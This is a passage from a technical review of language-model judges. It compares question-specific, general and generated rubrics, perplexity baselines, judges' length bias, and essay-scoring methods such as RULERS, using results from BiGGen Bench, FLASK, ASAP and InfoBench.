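Combining all five judges was hardly better than using GPT-4 Turbo alone. Running one weak judge several times helped more. The majority score from three runs of Prometheus 2 correlated at 0.502 with the human ratings, up from 0.471 for a single run. Five runs raised the correlation only to 0.503.

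Prometheus 2 BGB is Prometheus 2 8x7B after further training on 50,490 judgments that GPT-4 made on this benchmark. According to the paper, the training data left out the four models whose responses the crowdworkers rated, but the paper's list of training models includes three of them. If the list is right, the judge was trained on GPT-4's scores for most of the test responses. Its result on FLASK is better evidence, because it was not trained on that benchmark. There, the extra training raised its correlation with human scores from 0.555 to 0.649, close to GPT-4's 0.679.

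Every judge did worst on either theory of mind or tool use, and disagreement among human raters doesn't seem to be the reason. In the qualifying test, raters agreed more on theory of mind (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.656) and tool use (0.734) than on grounding (0.592), where three of the five judges did best. For theory of mind, the poor results may be partly because the responses were similar in quality, which usually lowers correlations. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for open chat models varied least on this capability.

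Errors on single responses matter less for ranking models, because many cancel out over hundreds of questions. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For the 42 models that appear on both Chatbot Arena and BiGGen Bench, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.879 with Prometheus 2 as the BiGGen Bench judge and 0.909 with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Length and other differences between judges and people

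In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the crowdworkers' ratings to find which features of a response lead judges to score it differently from people. Their six judges included Prometheus 2 8x7B and Selene Mini. Each judge had the question's rubric but no reference answer.

The method assumes that every response has an underlying human score on a continuous scale, and that the judge's underlying score is a shifted version of it:

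Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature of the response, such as its length, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each γ measures how much that feature moves the judge's score when the human score stays the same. Four cut-offs then divide the continuous scale into scores from 1 to 5. The probability that a rater's score falls above a cut-off c is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(Z − c))

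The researchers estimated each judge's underlying scores from the probability it gave to every possible score. They read these probabilities directly from OpenAI's models and estimated them from 50 repeated runs for the open models. Then they looked for the values of β and γ that best predicted the human ratings.

A negative γ means that judges give a feature less credit than people do. Text length had the largest coefficient for every judge and was always negative: −0.74 for Prometheus 2, −0.44 for Selene Mini, and between −0.39 and −0.83 for the others. For Prometheus 2, e^−0.74 is about 0.48, so if people rate two responses equally and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one has about half the shorter one's odds of getting above any given score.

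This can be true even though judges are known to prefer long answers, if people prefer them even more. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between length and score in 78,795 judgments by GPT-4 Turbo, and took this as evidence that their results were free of length bias. But if people give longer responses higher scores, a judge whose scores don't depend on length still differs from them.

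The finding depends on an assumption about the length measure, which uses principal component analysis to combine counts of words, characters, sentences and distinct words into one number. The published procedure does not determine whether a higher number means a longer or a shorter text, and the conclusion holds only if it means longer, as Maia Polo and colleagues assume. The results are also associations, so people may have liked some other quality of long responses. And each judge has its own underlying scale, so a judge with a larger coefficient than another is not necessarily more biased.

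Most of the smaller differences were also in the same direction for all six judges. All six gave less credit than people did for positive wording, and four gave clearly more credit for blocks of code.

A small number of human ratings can partly correct a judge's scores. Maia Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 ratings to recalibrate the judges' scores, and accuracy improved on questions outside that sample. They also gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 of the rated responses as scored examples in its prompt, which helped only slightly, although they tested this on one random split of the data.

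### Specific rubrics against general ones

Kim and colleagues tested whether the specific rubrics helped by replacing them with either Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench prompt, which lists general qualities, or a set of seven skill rubrics from FLASK. GPT-4 Turbo and Prometheus 2 BGB both agreed with people most closely when they had the question's own rubric, and least closely with the FLASK rubrics. Prometheus 2 BGB with specific rubrics agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did with the MT-Bench prompt.

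Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, ran a similar comparison with four judge models, using the crowdworkers' ratings. They left out the reference answers because they had noticed that judges often relied on them and overlooked the rubric. They also had each judge write its own rubric for every question, and tried a deliberately irrelevant text in place of a rubric. The table gives average Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

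| Guidance in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How well does the response address the instruction?" | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| MT-Bench list of qualities | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
| FLASK skill rubrics | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.176 | 0.055 | 0.260 | 0.308 |
| Rubric written by the model | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
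| BiGGen Bench's own rubric | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

The benchmark's own rubrics raised the correlation over the best general prompt by about 0.13 for the two stronger judges and by between 0.06 and 0.08 for the other two.

All four judges did worse with FLASK's detailed rubrics than with a single plain question, so more detail did not help by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that FLASK's skills suited its own questions because its creators matched each skill to questions where it naturally applied, whereas the BiGGen Bench questions were written before their criteria.

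The irrelevant texts included advice on greeting a client from Saudi Arabia. With one of these as its rubric, Llama 3.1 70B gave scores that had almost no relation to people's scores, which suggests that it applied the text. Prometheus 2 did about as well with an irrelevant rubric as with the plain question, so it probably made little use of what was in the rubric field. Huang and colleagues had found something similar when they changed the criterion for the first Prometheus. But Prometheus 2 must have used rubrics to some extent, because the benchmark's own rubrics improved its scores.

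The comparison favours the benchmark's own rubrics because the human raters used them too, while a judge given the MT-Bench list applied a different standard. The results therefore show that a specific rubric can convey people's standard to a judge, but not that it helps the judge recognise quality by some independent measure. This is still useful to anyone who wants a model to apply a particular standard.

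The size of the benefit depended on the capability, as the figures for GPT-4o-mini show.

| Capability | Plain question | Rubric written by the model | BiGGen Bench's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.664 |
| Grounding | 0.361 | 0.506 | 0.612 |
| Instruction following | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.597 |
| Refinement | 0.222 | 0.326 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning | 0.478 | 0.553 | 0.631 |
| Planning | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.641 |
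| Theory of mind | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| Tool use | 0.481 | 0.492 | 0.448 |

Safety probably gained most because the best response often does not do what the user wants. Some tasks require the model to keep a secret or refuse to write discriminatory code. A judge that rates how well a response addresses the instruction may reward behaviour that the rubric penalises. In planning and tool use, a response that carries out the instruction well is usually also a good one, so rating how well it addresses the instruction is already roughly the right criterion. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, with a large gain on safety and little or none on planning and tool use.

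### Rubrics that the judge model writes itself

SPRI, the method that Zhan and colleagues developed, writes a rubric for each question in a loop:

1. The model reads the question and drafts a rubric, with three BiGGen Bench rubrics from the same capability as examples.
2. Prometheus 2 8x7B, acting as a critic, writes feedback on the draft and scores its usefulness from 1 to 5.
3. If the score is below 4, the model revises the draft. The loop ends when a draft scores at least 4, or after four rounds.

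The same model then grades the responses with the finished rubric. The whole process averaged 4.6 to 4.9 model calls, compared with one for a ready-made rubric.

Results with the generated rubrics were about 0.07 lower on average than with human-written rubrics, though Zhan and colleagues describe them as on par. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the generated rubrics provided a little over 40% of the improvement that the benchmark's own rubrics made over the MT-Bench list. With Mixtral, the generated rubrics did slightly worse than the plain question.

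The three example rubrics were essential. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.410 for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, slightly below the result with the MT-Bench list. With unrelated examples, it was lower still. The method therefore reduces rubric writing but still needs some good rubrics to start from, in this case 24 for eight capabilities.

Generated rubrics fell furthest short on safety, at 0.385 compared with 0.664 for GPT-4o-mini. A model can often work out what a good maths solution should contain, but the right response to a sensitive request depends more on what the question's author wants, which may not be clear from the question.

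### When a rubric for every question is worth the cost

The more often a rubric is used, the less it costs per response. Kim and colleagues tested 103 models, so they used most of their rubrics to grade about a hundred responses each. Human grading would have been far more expensive. The team paid crowdworkers £9 an hour, or £2,667 in total, to grade 2,780 responses, which is roughly £1 and six minutes per response. At that rate, grading all 78,795 responses that GPT-4 Turbo judged would have cost about £75,000.

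Question-specific rubrics are less practical for a company that grades its chatbot's replies to customers, since most questions come up only once. Writing a rubric and a reference answer by hand would take longer than reading the reply and scoring it. The realistic choices are a general rubric, a rubric for each type of question, or one that a model generates.

The results by capability suggest that handwritten rubrics are most worthwhile for safety, grounding and instruction following. On planning and tool use, GPT-4o-mini did about as well with one plain question as with a specific rubric. A better judge can also make up for the lack of a rubric. GPT-4o-mini with the plain question (0.377) came close to Prometheus 2 with the benchmark's own rubrics (0.386). The two stronger judges in this comparison gained the most from specific rubrics, but both date from 2024, and newer models may be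 better at inferring what a question requires without a rubric.

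## An experiment that compared short instructions with detailed rubrics

A language model judge can agree with people without following its rubric, because it may have learned in training what good writing looks like. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving judges increasingly detailed instructions and measuring how much their agreement with people improved. On average, detailed rubrics increased agreement only a little.

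Earlier work had given some reason to doubt the scores that models assign. Models tend to favour their own writing, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links this preference to how familiar a text is to the model. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edits to texts, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that judges confused the criteria with one another. A fluency score may therefore partly measure something else, such as relevance.

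### Four levels of instruction

Murugadoss and colleagues compared three prompts with a baseline with no prompt. The table shows how they differ when the task is to judge whether a story is logical.

| Setting | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | None; the score depends on how predictable the story is to the model |
| Generic prompt | Rate the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good) |
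| Criterion name | The same, with the word "Logicality" under the heading "Rubrics" |
| Full rubric | A definition (how far the story obeys common sense) and five level descriptions, from "full of absurd things" to complete agreement with common sense |

None of the prompts included a reference answer or asked for feedback, so the experiment tests the rubric without the other main parts of the Prometheus template. The team took 20 scores for each response at a temperature of 0.3 and averaged them.

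Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a response of T tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for t = 1 to T)

The part in brackets is the loss that Kim and colleagues used to train Prometheus, except that x is now the task and the yₜ are the response's tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of ¼, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for ordinary, well-formed text and high for garbled or surprising text. A positive correlation in the results below presumably means that people gave higher scores to more predictable texts.

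A response's perplexity is the same whether the criterion is fluency or surprise, and the generic prompt doesn't name a criterion. If these two settings match people's scores on a criterion as well as the full rubric does, a general sense of quality is enough to score that criterion.

### How much the rubric added

The researchers used eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria. The table gives each judge's average Pearson correlation with those scores. There are no perplexity figures for the two OpenAI models.

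| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |

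Murugadoss and colleagues report an overall gain of no more than 4% from more detailed instructions. Most of that gain came from naming the criterion. Averaged over the six general models, the correlation rose from 0.304 with the generic prompt to 0.341 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.358 when it also included the definition and level descriptions. Adding the definition and level descriptions barely raised the correlation for GPT-4 Turbo. It raised the correlation by over 0.05 for the two smallest general models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while Phi-3's fell.

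With a full rubric, Prometheus 2's scores agreed with human judgments less closely than its perplexity did. The team left out Prometheus 2's results with the shorter prompts because they were very poor. The test was unfavourable to Prometheus 2, which had learned to write feedback before giving a score and to rely on a reference answer.

The benefit of a full rubric depended on the dataset. These figures are averages over the judges.

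| Dataset | Texts | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| HANNA | Stories | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| ROSCOE | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Topical-Chat | Conversations | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
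| FLASK | Chatbot answers | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| InstruSum | Summaries written to instructions | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.179 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |

On the two story datasets and ROSCOE, the full rubric improved the result by 0.04 to 0.07 over the criterion name alone. On the other five datasets, the change was between −0.014 and +0.007. The full rubric therefore gave a modest benefit on some tasks and none on the rest, a difference that an average over all eight would not show.

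### Familiar and unfamiliar criteria

The researchers sorted the 34 criteria into four groups:

- Content criteria concern how well the text presents its material, such as fluency.
- Engagement criteria concern the reader's involvement, such as surprise and empathy in stories.
- Integrity criteria concern logic and consistency.
- Relevance criteria concern how well the response fits the task.

A full rubric helped most with engagement criteria. People who agree on what makes a sentence grammatical may still disagree on how surprising a story must be to earn a 4, so the level descriptions give the judge information it could not have inferred. But even GPT-4 Turbo's scores on these criteria had a correlation of only 0.32 with human scores, about the same as the much smaller Llama 3 8B's (0.30). For empathy, human scores varied widely, while most models gave nearly every story the same score.

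More detailed prompts barely improved the evaluation of fluency. The average correlation was 0.310 with the generic prompt, 0.314 when the prompt named the criterion, and 0.312 with the full rubric. Language models are trained on mostly fluent text, so a definition of fluency adds little.

The fluency rubric may also have been very short. Murugadoss and colleagues took their rubrics from each dataset's guidelines for human raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces SummEval's fluency instructions, which ask whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical but don't describe any score level. It also reports that three later papers gave judges different instructions for the same fluency scores. One didn't define fluency, and the scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Fluency results on SummEval are therefore hard to compare across papers.

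Perplexity did best on the content criteria, with an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for judges with simple prompts. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that perplexity is the better choice for simple judgments of text quality, but the results for individual criteria make this conclusion less convincing.

| Content criterion | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
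|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Harmlessness | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.928 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |
| Metacognition (awareness of one's own limits) | 0.374 | 0.454 | 0.436 | 0.330 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |

The perfect correlation for harmlessness is almost certainly due to chance in a small sample. The scores come from FLASK, where harmlessness is one of the two rarest skills. Ye and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.552 among their human raters on this skill, so perplexity would be very unlikely to match the raters' scores perfectly over many responses. Murugadoss and colleagues instead suggest that training models to avoid harmful text may explain the result.

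The readability correlation of 0.731 is also implausibly high, because the FLASK raters barely agreed on readability (alpha = 0.089). If that is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of three raters' average as 3 × 0.089 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.089) = 0.23. Even a perfect measure of readability should then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48.

The average over the other five criteria is 0.422 for perplexity, 0.451 for the generic prompt and 0.472 for the criterion name. Perplexity still has a clear lead on fluency and a small one on completeness. The lead on completeness may partly reflect length, since long answers tend to be more complete and a model can often predict later tokens more easily because it has more context.

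Perplexity correlated only weakly with human scores for groundedness in Topical-Chat, which measure whether a response kept to the facts it was given. The correlation was between 0.007 and 0.108, depending on the model. Larger judges generally did better on this criterion, but a full rubric lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation from 0.365 to 0.318.

The judge's ability mattered even more for logical correctness. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.68, while Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 reached 0.34 and 0.33. Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo gave mostly high scores, even to wrong answers. A general rubric doesn't contain the correct answer, which may be why the reference answer mattered more than the rubric in the FLASK and Prometheus ablations.

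The experiment cannot fully distinguish a model that follows the rubric from one that applies a learned idea of quality, because both usually give similar scores. For example, a judge that follows a fluency rubric and one that ignores it would both give an ungrammatical summary a low score. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that future work test instructions that contradict what the model learned. BiGGen Bench's rubrics, which made more difference, contain question-specific requirements that a general sense of quality is less likely to cover.

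### Long and short rubrics for essays

Teachers and examiners often write much longer rubrics than those in most of these datasets. Yoshida (2025) tested whether the extra length helps in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, using 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. The full rubric had 375 words, and Yoshida's simplified version had 78, with one line per score. A 3, for example, was for an essay that stays on topic but is shallow or unclear, with a narrow range of language and some mistakes. A third prompt only asked for a rating from 0 to 5.

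The measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a standard one in essay scoring. It works like Cohen's kappa but also takes the size of each error into account:

QWK = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼ × Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of wᵢⱼ × Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (U − L)²

Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater gives i and the other gives j, Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance, and L and U are the lowest and highest scores. An error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

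For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric beat the simplified one by less than 0.01, a difference that was statistically significant only because there were so many essays. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was not significant. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. The simplified rubric also shortened the prompt, from 990 tokens to about 620 for GPT-4o-mini.

Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric became more detailed, giving higher scores that were further from the experts' scores. Yoshida suggests that the longer prompt may have made the model worse at following its instructions.

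The test could have missed some of the benefit of a detailed rubric. The dataset's expert ratings are only low, medium or high, so Yoshida counted every score above 3 as high and every score below 3 as low. If the full rubric helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5, the result would not show it. The published template also includes an instruction to follow "the rubric below", which may have confused the models when the prompt had no rubric.

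Yoshida concludes that none of the four models was ready for practical use with prompting alone, because their QWK was around 0.6, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. All four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

### Three ways to lose the benefit of a rubric

A small gain from a detailed rubric may also mean that the judge uses the rubric badly. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, identify three problems:

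- The judge interprets the rubric anew each time, so its standard can shift with the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria.
- It gives scores without evidence that anyone can check against the text.
- It uses the scale differently from people, for example by being too generous.

The third problem fits Yoshida's result for Gemini, whose scores became too high. It explains less of the first experiment, because a constant shift in a judge's scores does not affect Pearson correlation. Averaging 20 scores would also have reduced random variation between runs, but not errors from consistently misreading the rubric.

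Hong and colleagues' remedy, RULERS, has three stages and does not require any further training of the judge.

A language model turns the rubric into a list of qualities, a 20-item checklist and rules for the evidence each item needs. For one set of school essays, the qualities were claim, evidence, organisation and language, and one checklist item asked whether the essay explained how its evidence supported its position. The checklist stays the same for every essay, which makes the standard consistent, but a vague or faulty rubric can still produce a bad checklist.

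The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the essay as evidence. A program checks that the quotations appear in the essay. The score for each quality is the sum of its marks divided by the maximum, converted to the rubric's scale. Suppose five items on organisation receive 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The total is 6 out of 10, so the score on a scale from 1 to 6 is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

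The last stage converts the judge's scores to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression trained on these texts predicts the human score from the scores for each quality and other information, such as the judge's confidence. The program then matches the distribution of its predictions to that of the human scores. For example, if a prediction is higher than 70% of those for the 200 texts, the final score is the 70th percentile of the human scores.

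In one example, a student had to write an essay persuading readers to join a programme that shipped aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave the essay 4 for its claim, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. The average was 3.5, and the last stage turned this into a 4, the same score as the human rater's.

### Where RULERS helped and where it did not

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other prompting methods on four datasets, using two OpenAI models and two Llama models. RULERS had the highest QWK in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. With GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, a set of argumentative essays, its QWK was 0.708, compared with 0.557 for the next best method, which scores each quality separately.

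The comparison gave RULERS an advantage because the other methods did not use the 200 human scores. The team therefore applied the same calibration (the third stage) to the scores GPT-4o-mini gave when it simply read the rubric and chose a number.

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (argumentative essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
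| WebNLG (sentences written from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

Calibration alone accounts for about a third of the improvement on the two essay datasets and just over half on the other two. The rest may not all come from better use of the rubric, because in the published essay example the regression also uses the essay's length, while direct scoring with calibration does not. Longer essays often get higher marks, and the team did not report a test of how much length contributed.

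RULERS was weakest on SummHF. With both Llama models, a simpler checklist method called CheckEval did better than RULERS, by 0.259 to 0.206 for the 8B model and 0.461 to 0.445 for the 70B model. Hong and colleagues suggest that these models may not have carried out the structured scoring reliably on this task. Even with GPT-4o-mini, RULERS led calibrated direct scoring by only about one standard error.

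RULERS also needs enough human scores. With 50 scored summaries instead of 200, its QWK on SummHF fell to 0.281, below the 0.362 for direct scoring with the same calibration. With 100, its QWK was still lower, at 0.339 compared with 0.374. On ASAP 2.0, however, 50 scored essays were enough for a QWK of 0.693.

Removing any one stage lowered agreement on all four datasets. On ASAP 2.0, QWK fell from 0.708 to 0.677 without the fixed checklist, to 0.683 without the quotations and to 0.657 without the step that matches the distribution of human scores. Most of these drops are too small relative to their standard errors to show which stage matters most. Even the weakest of these versions had much higher agreement than direct scoring, so no single stage explains all of the improvement on essays.

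The method used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring. Each new task also needs its own checklist and human scores, so the method suits an exam with thousands of essays better than a one-off evaluation.

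## Essay scoring and instruction following: adding examples and splitting criteria

Besides lengthening the level descriptions, a prompt writer can add scored examples or use an analytic rubric, which replaces one overall score with several separate ones. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues tested both changes in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), using two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to judge school essays and chatbots' responses to instructions. Examples and extra context improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion, but on average they made no difference to Llama's. Splitting the overall score did not reliably help either model.

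### Texts that people had scored in two ways

The essays come from ASAP, a collection in which trained raters gave each school essay one overall score. An extension, ASAP++, adds scores from other raters on separate criteria. Huynh and colleagues used three of the eight writing tasks.

| Writing task | Type of essay | Overall scale | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive essay | 1 to 6 | Ideas, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions |
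| 4 | Response to a story | 0 to 3 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity |
| 6 | Response to an excerpt | 0 to 4 | The same four as task 4 |

The two sets of scores measure slightly different things. On task 1, ASAP's raters were told to ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, but ASAP++ has a criterion for conventions.

InfoBench, the source of the chatbot responses, allows a cleaner comparison. It has 50 instructions with five responses to each. Three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each part of the instruction. For an instruction to produce two tables with three columns each, one question is whether there are exactly two tables, and another is whether both have three columns.

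### How the judges' scores work

The judges' scores are averages weighted by probability, much as in G-Eval. If the judge gives each possible score sᵢ a probability pᵢ, its final score is:

r = (sum of pᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ (sum of pᵢ)

Suppose a judge assigns 30% probability to a 3, 50% to a 4, 10% to a 5, and the remaining 10% to words that are not scores. The result is (0.9 + 2.0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.9 = 3.78. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability on valid scores, keeps the other 10% from lowering the result. For a yes-or-no question, yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so a judge with 60% on yes and 20% on no gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

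The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau and compared five versions of the judge's prompt:

| Version | Scores requested | Scored examples | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original overall rubric | One | 10 to 18 for essays, none for instructions | One |
| Overall rubric with three examples | One | High, medium and low | One |
| Criteria together | One per criterion | None | One |
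| Criteria separately | One per criterion | None | One per criterion |
| Fully edited | One per criterion | High, medium and low, with extra context | One per criterion |

The human scores stayed the same throughout, because the edits applied only to the judges' prompts.

### Examples and context on essays

The table gives tau for the five criteria of task 1.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, together | GPT-4o, separately | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, together | Llama, separately | Llama, edited |
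|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.448 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.455 | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.512 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The separate and edited versions both use one call per criterion, so the difference between them comes from the examples and context. For GPT-4o, adding them raised agreement significantly on all 13 criteria across the three tasks. The gains were 0.05 to 0.11 on task 1, but only 0.01 to 0.03 on task 4, where agreement was already above 0.62.

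Llama became significantly worse on three criteria of task 1 and significantly better on two of task 6, with no clear change on the other eight. It had started well ahead of GPT-4o on task 1. The edits mostly closed that gap, perhaps because the examples gave GPT-4o a standard closer to the one Llama was already using.

The experiment cannot show how much of GPT-4o's gain came from the examples alone, because the added context also included instructions that the examples did not convey, such as to score unfinished essays on the work completed. The team also tried only one set of three examples for each task.

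The results for the overall rubrics differ slightly because these rubrics started with 10 to 18 examples, which the edit reduced to three. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on task 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on task 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on task 6. The original examples for tasks 1 and 4 included explanations of their scores, while those for task 6 did not. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores. However, task 6 also differs in having a rubric written only for that task.

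### Scoring criteria together or separately

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, its first score may bias the later ones. Huynh and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Using a separate call for each criterion keeps the earlier scores out of the judge's context.

For Llama, separate calls gave significantly better agreement on 11 of the 13 essay criteria and never significantly worse. For GPT-4o, agreement was significantly better on six criteria and significantly worse on four. Two of those four were the content scores on tasks 4 and 6. Content came first in the list, so no earlier scores could influence it.

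Separate scores may be useful in themselves, for example to show a student what to work on, but they are less clearly useful for predicting an overall score. To combine them, the team used Pareto dominance, which counts one essay as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 5 beats one with 4, 3, 3 and 5. Neither it nor an essay with 4, 3, 4 and 5 beats the other, because each scores higher on one criterion.

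The next table shows how closely the judges matched people's overall scores, using the best prompt version for each approach. The last column compares people's overall scores with their separate scores combined.

| Writing task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, overall | Llama, combined | People, overall and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
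| 4 | 0.695 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.656 |
| 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 | 0.681 |

Combining separate scores improved results by at most 0.01 and worsened them by more than 0.10 in one case. Pareto dominance may be partly responsible, because it leaves many pairs of essays undecided. The researchers chose it because the criteria in ASAP and ASAP++ do not match, which makes any set of weights arbitrary. An average might have worked better, but they did not report one.

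Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that detailed descriptions can also have opposite effects in the two formats. They compared a short prompt, which gave only the scale and any criterion names, to one that contained the full rubric. None of their prompts included scored examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, their best judge, in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

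| Dataset | Scores per essay | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | 3 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | 0.321 | 0.235 |

With the full rubric, all five judges in the study did better on ASAP 2.0 and worse on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two did worse, two did slightly better and one stayed the same.

The full ELLIPSE rubric has a paragraph for each of five levels on six criteria, or 30 descriptions, so the judge may not have distinguished them reliably. The rubric also made Llama 3.1 70B harsher, with scores averaging 0.83 points below people's instead of 0.66. On ASAP 2.0, however, the full rubric reduced the judge's average shortfall from 0.39 points to 0.05. The datasets differ in other ways, including their writers and scales, so the number of criteria may not fully explain the different results.

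### Splitting instructions into yes-or-no questions

On InfoBench, Huynh and colleagues obtained the following values of tau.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, separately, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| Yes-or-no questions, together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

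Adding examples raised agreement on the overall score for both judges, but neither gain was statistically significant. With only 250 responses, even Llama's gain of 0.108 could be due to chance.

Examples had little effect on the yes-or-no answers in InfoBench, perhaps because they were less relevant than the example essays. The InfoBench examples came from other instructions with different questions, while each example essay had the same writing task and rubric as the essay being scored.

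The yes-or-no versions have lower figures than the overall scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that aggregation may be the cause, because the share of yes answers weights every question equally. But according to the notes on their results, these figures compare the judge's answers with the experts' one question at a time, before any aggregation.

Asking all the questions in one call caused the largest drop, lowering GPT-4o's tau from 0.464 to 0.167. When the judges answered the questions together, they leaned heavily towards yes. Separate calls produced a mix of answers closer to the experts'.

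Another effect comes from the measure itself. Yes-or-no answers contain many ties, and the version of tau used here cannot reach 1 when one rater has many more ties than the other. If a share q of the experts' answers is yes, then 2q(1 − q) of all pairs contain one yes and one no. A judge with no tied scores that ranks every yes above every no would reach only:

maximum tau = 2q(1 − q) ÷ √(2q(1 − q)) = √(2q(1 − q))

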